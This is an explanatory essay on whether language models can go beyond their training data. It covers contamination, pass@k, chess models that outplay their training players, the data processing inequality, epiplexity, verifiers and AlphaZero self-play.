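# Can language models go beyond their training data? Reasoning strength and sustained attention

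## What would it mean for a model to exceed its training data?

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and returns a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word or a piece of one. To produce text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In the first phase of training, developers run the network over text that people wrote, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to predict the next token. Inkling, which Thinking Machines Lab released in July 2026, was trained on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video (Willison, 2026).

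A base model continues documents and does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. They commission some of the material for this training from people. In *LLMs Aren't Just "Trained On the Internet" Anymore*, Pike (2024) objected to the common view that models are trained only on the web. Laboratories also had people rate the models' answers, and reportedly paid one contractor, Scale, more than $1 billion a year for annotation and for new text by lawyers, poets and academics.

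Developers also use reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at a mathematical problem or a program, and a verifier, such as a proof checker, a test suite, an experiment or an expert, determines which are correct. The algorithm then raises the probability of the token sequences that led to correct answers. The model is learning from text it wrote itself, and the feedback on it need not come from any human document.

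A model's weights stay fixed after training, but the user can still decide how much computation goes into an answer. The model can write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, or attempt the same question many times. It can also work inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other agents to work with.

A language model can easily produce sentences that nobody has written, but this proves little, because most new combinations of words are false or meaningless. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this point, defining a discovery as a true statement that is absent from the training set and a hallucination as a false statement. A model that goes beyond its data draws both from the same pool of candidate statements. At what the paper calls the frontier,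 where the data make a statement plausible but don't settle whether it is true, the ratio of hallucinations to discoveries depends on how often the model's candidates are true. If half of them are true, the model produces one hallucination per discovery; if one in ten is true, it produces nine.

### Five claims under one phrase

People who say a model has gone beyond its training data may mean any of five things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

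The most modest claim is *recall*, meaning that the model has brought back something that experts had forgotten or never noticed. In January 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several of the Erdős problems, questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős whose status is tracked on the site erdosproblems.com. Number 397, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), turned out to be an exercise from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. To establish recall, someone has to find the earlier text and show that the model had met it, in training or through a search tool. Otherwise, the model may have worked out the answer itself. Tallies of AI successes often mix recall with new work. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, discusses a screening of 700 conjectures that the Erdős catalogue listed as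 open. The screening's headline figure of 13 combines new solutions with answers that the system found in the literature.

*Combination* joins facts that the data state only separately. If one document names a composer's teacher and another gives the teacher's birthplace, a model that can say where the composer's teacher was born has stated something that neither document contains. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a network of invented facts about fictional entities, divided among simulated experts who each knew and wrote about only one cluster. The researchers asked a small model questions that needed one fact from each of two experts. It answered 34% correctly, compared with 20% for a baseline that guesses from which names and relations tend to occur together, and over 60% when it wrote down the intermediate step. This is the kind of evidence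 needed to show combination, because the researchers made the data and knew that no document contained the joined fact, and the baseline shows how well association alone would do.

*Transcendence* is a claim about level of performance: the model outperforms every individual whose data it was trained to imitate. Abreu and colleagues write R(h) for the average score of the model h on some test and R(f₁), …, R(fₖ) for the scores of the k contributors. Transcendence then means

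R(h) > max R(fᵢ), the maximum running over all contributors i.

In one experiment, 100 simulated experts each got only 20% of the facts right and made random errors on the rest. A model trained on their writings got more than 80% right when it always gave its most likely answer. Each correct answer was already in the data, among wrong answers that disagreed with each other. Proving transcendence requires scoring every contributor on the same test, which is simple with simulated experts but impossible with everyone who has written on the web. Researchers usually compare the model with a sample of human experts instead, which doesn't show whether it outperforms people outside the sample.

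A *new result* is a true statement, with its proof or evidence, that nobody had before. The best-known example is the counterexample to Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which an internal OpenAI model found and the company announced on 20 May 2026 (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026). A new result must be shown to be both correct and novel. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, but this settles correctness only if the formal statement expresses the original question. To check novelty, researchers search the literature and rely on specialists' memories, and both sometimes miss earlier work. Even *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a curated collection of open research problems, had to drop a group theory question after a second review showed that the answer was already in print.

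The most ambitious claim is that a model could invent a *new concept* that changes a field. IISc's *FIRESIDE CHAT* records a conversation at the Indian Institute of Science in February 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a test of this. He would train a system on nothing later than 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He said that the systems of the time could not. Heise's *Google DeepMind CEO* reports that he wants groundbreaking conjectures, and that solving an existing one would not satisfy him.

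Direct evidence for a new concept comes slowly, since a concept changes a field only when other people take it up. *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) offers a smaller, quicker test. Its problems include constraints that rule out the familiar answer and leave exactly one correct structure, which a model must find to pass. But the test supplies the constraints and the form of the answer, and Einstein had to find those too. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) raises a different doubt, that a model might produce a successful hypothesis through statistical learning over human text without having inferred it from the evidence. The hypothesis would be just as new, but its origin would affect how far we should expect the success to be repeated elsewhere.

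### Why the boundary is hard to find

Each of these claims depends on what the model saw in training. The training distribution is the range of texts and tasks, with their frequencies, from which a model learned. In theory, an input lies outside this distribution if it had no chance of occurring there, and Abreu and colleagues define their test of combination this way. In practice, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) and *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) both say that training on web-scale text has made it hard to tell what lies outside. *At the Edge of Understanding* therefore used a simpler case. It trained a small model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which should contain almost no spelling mistakes, and then gave the model misspelled words.

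A test can also resemble a model's training data in only some respects. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, notes that a model may look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, but fail when the goal, the form of the interaction or a hidden assumption changes.

Secrecy makes matters worse. Pike observes that OpenAI described GPT-3's data in some detail in 2020, but that the leading laboratories have since become more secretive. Outsiders can use statistical tests to estimate whether a given text was in a model's pretraining data. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) proposes one such test, partly because datasets are growing larger and more opaque. But these tests mostly check for specific wording, so they can miss an answer that appears in the data in other words.

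Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in the training data. On a contaminated test, recall can be mistaken for evidence of any of the stronger claims. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) measured how common contamination is in Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. They searched 1% of its pretraining text and all of its later training data for items that pose the same task as a benchmark question in different words. They found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming tasks, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

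In a further experiment, they trained the model on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form, and its accuracy on the other half also rose by about 20 percentage points. Its accuracy on a related benchmark did not change. The team concludes that such gains are narrow, which is plausible, but the model scored close to chance on the related benchmark (28%, where guessing gives about 24%), so a broader gain might not have shown up there. The MBPP figure also needs careful interpretation. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which almost any large collection of code would contain. Whether training on such code counts as contamination or as learning to program depends partly on how contamination is defined.

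Dates separate new material from training data more cleanly. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models, with knowledge cutoffs in June and August 2024, on a database of materials as it stood in November 2024. They then asked the models for the formulas of materials added to the database between then and September 2025. Only an exact match counted, so a different material with the right properties was marked wrong. The design is strong but doesn't fully rule out earlier exposure, since a material may be on record elsewhere before it enters a database.

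Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used a much earlier cutoff, training a model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. This was a step toward the test that Hassabis described. Later information leaked into even this corpus, because old books carry modern introductions and some documents bear false dates. As a result, the model had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

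Another safeguard is to test models on open problems. If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't be in any training corpus, however large or secret. But a problem labeled "open" may already have been solved, and even if it hasn't, the ideas needed to solve it may be scattered through the data.

### Reasoning strength and sustained attention

A new result that has passed every check may have come from either reasoning strength or sustained attention. *Reasoning strength* is how likely a model is to solve a given problem in one attempt of fixed length. *Sustained attention* is how much effort is spent on a problem: the number of attempts, their length, and how long the model persists on unpromising routes. A mathematician writing in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) observed that the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from systems that work through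 entire lists of problems, "a vast expansion of the attention aimed at mathematical problems". *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) acknowledges that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and could be solved by slightly modifying known techniques, but it names exceptions.

The definition of strength fixes the length of the attempt because otherwise a model that thinks for ten hours would look stronger than an identical one that stops after a minute. When Uzunoglu and colleagues let the same trained model reason for longer, it recovered more of the unseen materials.

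"Attention" also has an unrelated technical meaning. Most current language models are transformers, networks that use an operation called attention to weigh the other tokens in the text when processing each one. That operation runs in every attempt, short or long. Sustained attention is an amount of effort, and the term would mean the same for a network of another design or for a person.

A short calculation shows how the two trade off. Let p be the probability that one attempt at a certain problem succeeds, so that it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not alter the chances of the next, the probabilities of failure multiply, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds. The probability of that is called pass@k:

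pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with p = 0.02 succeeds on 2% of single attempts, but the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. A model ten times as strong, with p = 0.2, reaches the same 87% in nine attempts (1 − 0.8^9). Someone who sees only the finished solution cannot tell which of the two models wrote it.

The formula requires independent attempts. Separate samples from an unchanged model on the same prompt meet this condition, but attempts by agents that read each other's notes do not. If p is zero, pass@k stays at zero however large k is. Levine and colleagues came close to this case when they gave models trained on pre-1931 text a hundred attempts at each of a set of Python exercises, with a few example programs to learn from. The correct solutions were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples, such as replacing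 a plus sign with a minus to undo a cipher.

Pass@k also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct, even if nobody could tell which one. Uzunoglu and colleagues drew sixteen answers per material and already knew the right formula, so they only had to look for a match. A chemist with sixteen candidates for a material that nobody has made would need another way to check them, and might have to test them in the laboratory.

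## Does learning to imitate people limit a model to human skill?

Pretraining rewards a base model for matching the text people wrote, whether or not that text is right. Suppose 30% of the chess players in its data fall into a trap. The model predicts best by giving the losing move a probability of 30%, and a program that draws moves from these probabilities will fall into the trap as often as the players did. By this argument, a perfect imitator has human skill, mistakes included, and an imperfect one has less. Anything better would have to come from another kind of training, such as reinforcement learning. Leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton take a similar view in an essay discussed in The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*.

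Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, the paper that introduced the term, proved a version of this argument. They assume that k experts all answer the same range of questions equally often, and that the model learns from unlimited data without error. The model's probability for each answer is then the average of the experts' probabilities. Its score R is therefore the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best of them:

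R(model) = (R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)) / k ≤ max R(fᵢ)

So under these assumptions, the limit on the model's skill is lower than the informal argument suggests. The model performs like the average contributor, and matches the best one only if all are equally good.

### Predicting what people recorded

Much of what people write records things they did not control. Yudkowsky (2023) pointed out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting such a record can take more skill than writing it. For example, someone can list products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, just by multiplying, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what comes next. Similarly, researchers writing the results section of a scientific paper only have to report what happened, while a model has to predict it. Yudkowsky also argued that a model need not share the errors it predicts,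 just as an actress can guess which mistakes a person will make without being prone to them herself.

The best-known example concerns Tycho Brahe, the astronomer who recorded the positions of the planets in the late 1500s but never found the laws behind them. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the If Anyone Builds It companion site to a book about the dangers of superhuman AI, describes a hypothetical model trained on texts up to 1601 that must predict each entry in Brahe's journal. Because the model would score better by predicting more accurately where Mars will appear, training would strengthen whatever parts of it helped work out how planets move, even though Brahe could not have taught it that.

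The example does show that training still rewards better predictions beyond human skill. Suppose one version of the model gives the correct next entry a probability of 10% and another gives it 50%. The standard penalty is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct entry, so the penalty is 3.3 bits for the first version and 1 bit for the second. Training favors the second version even if no one alive could have made that prediction.

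Training may still never arrive at the second version. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that the lowest possible penalty is a poor guide to the penalty a particular system will reach, which depends on its design and its limits. Yudkowsky himself thought it obvious that GPT would not learn to factor products of large primes. The incentive may also be very weak. If Brahe's journal held 10,000 entries of one token each, the second version would reduce the total penalty by about 23,000 bits. Averaged over a training set of 45 trillion tokens, the size of Inkling's, that is about half a billionth of a bit per token.

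*If Anyone Builds It* claims only that a model could surpass people "in principle", and adds that current language models don't seem to have quite reached that point. Its real-world example is AlphaGo, which learned from human games of Go and then beat the best players. But AlphaGo also improved by playing against itself and searched through possible future moves before choosing each one, so its success doesn't show what imitation alone can do.

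In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ran something close to the Brahe experiment. They simulated ten million solar systems under Newton's laws and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the planets' successive positions. Its predictions for solar systems it had not seen were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean no error).

The team then tested whether the model had learned the law of gravity. They trained it further on a small sample of the true forces acting on the planets, reasoning that a model that had learned Newtonian mechanics would need only a few examples to predict the rest. Its predictions were poor. The team also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems, then used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers implied. The program found a different law for each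 of five samples of solar systems. Newton's force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. One of the model's implied laws was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out the distance. When the team gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (*From Kepler to Newton*, 2026) traced part of this failure to the model's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token. The tokens started with random representations, so the network had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues gave their transformer the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the past positions during training so that small errors would not build up.

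What the new model learned depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100, its internal activity was closer to Kepler's description of planetary motion, encoding the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost exactly (R² about 0.998) and the gravitational forces less precisely (about 0.9). With two, it was closer to Newton's description, encoding the forces almost exactly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

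The Keplerian model was also the better predictor, so the training objective did not favor Newton's account. Liu and colleagues chose two positions because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two. They also had to know about force to look for it inside the network, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The Brahe argument therefore establishes an incentive, but whether training can act on it has to be tested case by case. In this case, training led a transformer to Kepler's ellipses, which Brahe never found, but it led to Newton's forces only after people who knew the answer had restricted the input. These models also learned from millions of error-free solar systems, while Brahe could observe only one.

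### Chess models that outplay their teachers

The Brahe argument doesn't apply well to chess moves, because a move is just a player's decision. The best prediction of a weak player's move is often a weak move. But the person running the model can decide how to pick moves from its predictions.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on human games from the chess site Lichess. They trained transformers with 50 million parameters on three sets of games, from players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500. These ratings use the Glicko-2 scale, on which an average player is rated about 1500. The training data gave each game only as a string of characters recording the moves and the result, without the rules, the position on the board or the players' ratings. To rate each model, the researchers had it play 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish. A model lost the game if it failed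 to produce a legal move in five tries.

The researchers varied the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favors likely moves. If the model gives a move y the probability p(y), the usual formula makes the chance of playing it

p(y)^(1/τ) / Σ p(z)^(1/τ), the sum running over all moves z,

where τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 the program follows the model's probabilities unchanged. As τ falls toward zero, it almost always plays the most likely move. Suppose that there are two moves, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. The program plays the first 60% of the time at τ = 1, 69% at τ = 0.5 and 98% at τ = 0.1.

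Temperatures ranged from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, although the paper elsewhere gives a rating nearer 1450 for the model capped at 1000. Both models beat their caps only at low temperatures. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass the players in its data. Its rating was similar to theirs, according to a blog post by Zhang and Malach (2024), also titled *Transcendence*.

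To see where the improvement came from, the researchers took positions from 100 games by the model capped at 1000 and used Stockfish to evaluate the moves the model would play at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Played Stockfish's first choice | Played one of Stockfish's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
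| 1.0 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |

The chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that the model improved on them mainly by blundering less.

Zhang and Malach got the idea for their study from an older chess program, Maia 1. It is a different type of neural network, trained on games by players rated between 1100 and 1200, and they report that it also plays better than those players, consistently at about 1500.

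### When the most common answer is the best one

Zhang and colleagues prove that a model outscores the best expert at every temperature below some threshold if, and only if, a version of the model that always gives its most likely answer also outscores that expert.

In the proof, as the temperature approaches zero, the model's choices and score approach those of a version that always picks the most likely answer. If that version scores higher than the best expert, so does the model at a low enough temperature above zero. (The paper defines temperature by a slightly different formula, but the limit is the same.) The theorem doesn't show that the most common answer is good, which depends on how the experts' errors are distributed.

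Consider five players who face many positions, each with one right move and one wrong one. Every player always makes the same choice when a position recurs, and is right in 70% of positions. The positions where they go wrong are independent of one another. A model trained equally on all five gives the right move a probability of 100% where all five find it, 60% where three do, and so on. At a temperature of 1 it is right 70% of the time, just like each player. Near zero it follows the majority, which is right whenever at least three players are:

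10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The model is now right in 84% of positions and beats all five players. With 25 such players it would reach about 98%.

Suppose instead that the five players learned from the same bad book, so they all go wrong in the same 30% of positions. Each player is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is also right only 70% of the time, so lowering the temperature doesn't change the accuracy. A mixture of the two cases is more realistic. Suppose all the players miss the right move in the same 20% of positions, and in the rest each is right 87.5% of the time, independently of the others. Each player still scores 70% overall. The majority scores 79%, and adding more players of the same kind can't raise that above 80%.

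Low temperature can also do harm when most players in the data make the same mistake, because the model then repeats it almost every time. If four of the five players choose the wrong move, the model plays the right one 20% of the time at a temperature of 1 and almost never near zero.

But the right answer only has to be more common than each wrong answer; it doesn't need a majority. Zhang and colleagues consider specialists who are perfect in their own area and guess at random everywhere else. If one of five specialists knows the answer to a question with ten possible answers, the right answer gets a probability of 28% and each wrong one gets 8%, because the other four specialists' guesses are spread evenly over all ten. Even one expert is enough if the expert's errors are random. A model trained only on the games of a player who sometimes picks a move at random will, at low temperature,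 play as that player would without the random moves.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model capped at 1500 failed to surpass its players because its data lacked diversity. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes scattered errors, but a 1500 player may not play like a 2000 player who makes such errors. In support of this, the researchers measured how much players' moves varied in common positions and found less variety in the datasets with higher caps. The measurement covers mostly openings and endgames, since middlegame positions rarely recur.

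The models' size is another possible explanation. All three were the same size and ended up near 1500, which is roughly what we would expect if a network of this size cannot play much better without seeing the board. Training a larger network on the same games would help to decide between the two explanations.

### Experts who know different things

The averaging proof assumed that every expert writes about every subject equally often. But lawyers write more about law than cryptographers do, and this difference alone can let a model outperform its sources. Abreu and colleagues call this *skill selection*. They call correcting scattered errors *skill denoising* and combining facts from different experts *skill generalization*. Three of the four authors also worked on the chess study, so their paper extends that work but isn't an independent check of it.

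Skill selection works without lowering the temperature. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions and 30% of cryptography questions correctly, and a cryptographer's scores are the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both, each scores 60%. If both wrote the same amount about each subject, a model that imitated them would also score 60%. But if each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, the model would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%.

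Abreu and colleagues state the general condition for two experts, a and b. A model that imitates their combined text can beat both only if, on average over the test questions x,

(rₐ(x) − r_b(x)) × (g(a|x) − g(b|x)) > 0,

where r is an expert's expected score on the question and g is the share of the text on it that the expert wrote. In words, the better expert on a question must tend to be the one who writes more about it.

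They tested this with their network of invented facts, which they divided into 5,000 areas of expertise. Each simulated expert knew only 1% of the facts, or 10% in another version, and was more likely to write about areas it knew. With enough experts, the model trained on their writings answered almost every question correctly. The model was more accurate when the experts kept more closely to their own areas.

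Selection can overcome a shared misconception, which denoising cannot, but only if the specialists write enough. If five lawyers know the correct answer to a legal question and 95 other people share a wrong one, the correct answer becomes the most common only if each lawyer writes more than 19 times as much about the question as each of the others. On subjects where everyone has an opinion, specialists may not write that much more than other people.

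The two modes also use different kinds of diversity in the data. Selection requires experts who know different things, while denoising requires experts who make different mistakes. In the earlier experiment with 100 error-prone experts, the model's advantage disappeared at a temperature of 1, where its accuracy stayed close to that of a single expert.

The model needed examples of joined facts to generalize. Before the two-expert test described earlier, Abreu and colleagues trained it on joined facts that a single expert could supply. Accuracy on the test rose steadily as they added these examples, reaching the 34% reported above with 80,000, which was all the experts could supply. With no more examples available, the team wrote the individual facts in more varied ways, which raised accuracy to 37%. Rewording the joined examples had no effect. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact,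 at least one expert could answer each step, so the task became skill selection.

### Better than each person, or better than all of them?

All three modes can make a model better than every individual in its data, but denoising does not make it better than the group. Zhang and Malach compare the chess model to a beginner who plays in front of an audience of 1000-rated players and always makes the move that most of them call out. The audience could play just as well by voting. Zhang and colleagues do not regard their own result as evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Selection likewise makes a model as good as a group that sends each question to the right specialist.

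Generalization beats any vote, because no member of the group has the answer to vote for, but it doesn't beat a group whose members can talk to each other. In the experiment by Abreu and colleagues, two experts who compared notes could have answered all the joined questions, while the model got many of them wrong even when it wrote down the intermediate step. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme doesn't cover discovering skills that nobody had. The Brahe argument describes this possibility, since records of the world can contain regularities that none of the people who wrote them down understood, alone or together.

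Matching an ideal group would still be a considerable achievement, because most of the people whose writing a model learns from have never met. Making fewer errors can also matter a great deal in long work, even when every step is within human ability. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps, errors are independent, and none can be corrected. Someone who gets each step right 95% of the time completes the proof about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to about 61%. So a model that gained only reliability from its data would be much more likely to finish the proof in one attempt, which counts as greater reasoning strength under the definition used here. It would still need to find the right steps, and for an open problem no contributor to its data has written out the whole sequence.

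## Can reasoning produce knowledge that the training data did not contain?

A model that proves an open conjecture has written something that no document in its training data contained. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, seems to rule this out. It concerns a source X we want to know about, data D that record something about X, and anything Z computed from D, such as a trained model and all the text it writes.

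The inequality measures information in bits. If X could be any of N equally likely possibilities, we are uncertain about it by log₂ N bits. The mutual information I(X; D) is the number of bits by which the data reduce that uncertainty. As long as Z depends on X only through D,

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D).

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. The information that D and Z together carry about X splits up in two ways:

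I(X; D) + I(X; Z | D) = I(X; Z) + I(X; D | Z),

where the bar means "once we know". The second term on the left is zero, because Z has nothing to add about X once we know D. None of the terms can be negative, so I(X; Z) can't exceed I(X; D).

If one of eight keys opens a door and a note narrows the choice to four, the note reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2. Translating the note, summarizing it or writing a book about it would still leave four keys to choose from.

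If this argument is right, a language model that reasons, or that trains on its own writing, can only rearrange what its data already contained. The blogger dblalock framed the objection as a puzzle: many papers report that one model can write useful training data for another, but according to the inequality, that text should contain no information beyond the first model's training set.

### Information that is present but out of reach

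The inequality is a theorem, so no model can violate it. But it counts any information the data determine as available, however long it would take to compute. Suppose the note gives the key's number as the three binary digits of π starting at the trillionth place. The note then carries all 3 bits needed to identify the key, but it doesn't help until someone computes the digits.

A theorem holds no Shannon information for someone who knows the axioms, because the axioms determine it. Mathematicians still learned something from Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but Shannon information does not measure what they learned.

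Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, work through a simple case. A list has n places, with a 1 in one of them and zeros everywhere else. The whole list shows where the 1 is, so it carries log₂ n bits about the position. A reader with time to inspect only b places learns, on average,

log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b) bits.

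With 1,024 places, the list carries 10 bits, and a reader who inspects half of it gets 5.5 bits. With more time, the reader could get the rest from the same list. Zenil and colleagues conclude that the inequality limits what any method can learn from given data, but that it can't be used to predict which methods will get close to that limit.

### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure of information that takes the learner's computation into account. Imagine sending someone a dataset X in as few bits as possible. You could first send a program P that gives every possible dataset a probability, and then use those probabilities to encode the actual one, which takes log₂ 1/P(X) bits. A longer program may predict better and so shorten the second part. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, let P* be the one that minimizes the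 expected total

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and E is the average over the datasets that the source could produce. The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of X. The second part of the message, encoded with P*, has an expected length called the *time-bounded entropy*. Epiplexity measures the structure that a learner with this much computation can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what still looks random to it.

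A thousand fair coin flips have about 1,000 bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity, because no program does better than a very short one that treats all sequences as equally likely. A long row of alternating zeros and ones has little of either.

Finzi and colleagues discuss three statements that classical information theory supports but that they consider misleading for real learners. One is that a fixed computation cannot add information. Their counterexample is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short seed of k bits into a string of n bits that looks random. The string's Shannon entropy is only k bits, since the seed determines it. But if secure generators exist, as cryptographers believe, the entropy is almost n bits for any learner limited to a feasible running time. This computation creates only noise, though, so the epiplexity barely rises.

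To find computations that create structure, the team used cellular automata. Each is a row of cells holding 0 or 1, and a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its own value and those of its two neighbors. They ran three rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. Rule 15 produces simple repeating patterns, which the model learned almost at once. The model made no progress on rule 30, because the result looked like pure noise. On rule 54, it improved slowly throughout training, and the epiplexity was high. The three programs are almost the same length and used the same amount of computation, but only rule 54 gave the model much to learn.

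Another of the three statements is that the order of the data makes no difference. The team trained models on chess games written with the final position either after or before the moves. Putting the position first makes the task harder, because the model has to work out how the game could have reached it. This order gave higher epiplexity. After further training, the model that learned from it was as good at chess puzzles as the other model and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

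The experiments on the last statement, that a model trained to match a process can't learn more than the process contains, are a controlled version of Yudkowsky's factoring example. In one, a program generated a sequence from a table of the probabilities with which eight symbols follow one another, then hid part of the table. The model learned to read the visible probabilities from the table and infer the hidden ones from the sequence, which the program never had to do. In a harder version, the researchers hid h bits of a cellular automaton's starting row. The computation the model needed grew exponentially with h, as if it were testing all 2^h possibilities.

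These results answer the objection in its simplest form, since the models did acquire procedures that the programs behind their data lacked. But statisticians already knew how to estimate a hidden probability, so the procedures were new only relative to the data. The theory is also weaker than the experiments. Finzi and colleagues prove that epiplexity can grow without limit, but the growth they guarantee is only about log n for data of n bits. They consider it likely, but do not prove, that a model may have to be larger, by any amount, than the program that generated its data.

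High epiplexity is not the same as understanding, either. When the team let a model write out the intermediate rows of rule 54, its predictions improved suddenly beyond a certain amount of computation, and the epiplexity fell. The model had probably found the short rule itself and no longer needed a large stock of approximate patterns. Similarly, a program that predicts planetary motion from Newton's law would be shorter than one that relies on tables.

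Measuring epiplexity is difficult too. The simplest estimate adds up how much the model's prediction error exceeds its final error over the course of training. A more rigorous method takes two to ten times as long, and their results can differ severalfold, though they usually rank datasets in a similar order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) notes that neither method naturally gives a low-compute signal for each batch of data, which developers would need to train a model directly for epiplexity. Despite these difficulties, physicists have taken up the idea, and *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) uses it to explain why simulating particle collisions is informative even when the physicist already knows the equations.

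### How much information a verifier supplies

The reader with four keys left can try them in the lock. The lock is a verifier, and finding the right key supplies the missing 2 bits. In general, picking the one correct answer out of N equally likely candidates supplies log₂ N bits. If any of M candidates would be correct, narrowing the N candidates to those M supplies log₂(N/M) bits.

Testing candidate answers provides information slowly. Each test has two possible outcomes, so it gives at most one bit, and far less when success is improbable. With 1,024 equally likely candidates, the first test gives about a hundredth of a bit on average, and finding the correct answer takes about 500 tests and gives 10 bits in total. If a model already assigns the right answer a probability of one in eight, it needs only 3 bits from the verifier, so stronger reasoning reduces the amount of testing needed.

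Li and colleagues use this to explain when models can improve by training on their own output. Let Zₜ be the model after t rounds and S the signal from a verifier. Then

I(X; Zₜ₊₁) ≤ I(X; Zₜ) + I(X; S | Zₜ).

Without a verifier the last term is zero, and the model can only keep or lose information about X. Random sampling doesn't help by itself, because it varies the candidates but carries no information about which are right. Zenil and colleagues add that a model trained only to imitate its predecessor best meets its training objective by becoming an exact copy. In practice each generation learns from a finite sample, so rare outputs tend to disappear.

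Li and colleagues saw something similar in their own unfinished work. They had a model judge answers and repeatedly trained it on its own earlier judgments. The answers it judged stayed the same, but it rejected more of them each round until it rejected nearly all. Each criticism looked reasonable, so nobody would have noticed the drift from inside the training loop.

They count a proof checker as a source of outside information, but it is one only in a limited sense. Lean's checker is a fixed program, so if a model's training data included the rules it applies, the data already determined whether a given proof would pass. The checker supplies the result of a computation that the model can't carry out reliably, so its log₂ N bits are new to a learner with limited computation but not to one with unlimited computation. The result of a laboratory measurement, by contrast, may be new to any learner,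 however much it can compute.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess from the rules by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. It chose each move by searching through possible continuations, guided by a neural network. It then trained the network to predict both the moves the search selected and the results of the games. As the network improved, the searches improved too, and AlphaZero trained against a stronger opponent.

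Finzi and colleagues point out that classical information theory describes this badly. The rules and the learning algorithm are short, and apart from random choices, they determine everything the program will learn. Yet AlphaZero became superhuman, and its network holds megabytes of information about openings, tactics and the value of pieces. This information was implicit in the rules, as a theorem is implicit in axioms, but extracting it took thousands of hours of computation on specialized chips.

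Self-play also avoids the problem of a model that judges itself. Zenil and colleagues observe that the rules and the definition of a win stay fixed, whatever the network learns. Each game's result supplies little information, at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits, because it can only be a win, a draw or a loss. But the program can play as many games as its owners can pay for. The chess models of the previous section learned only from human moves and stopped at a rating of about 1500. Self-play may not account for the whole difference, because those models were also small and did not search.

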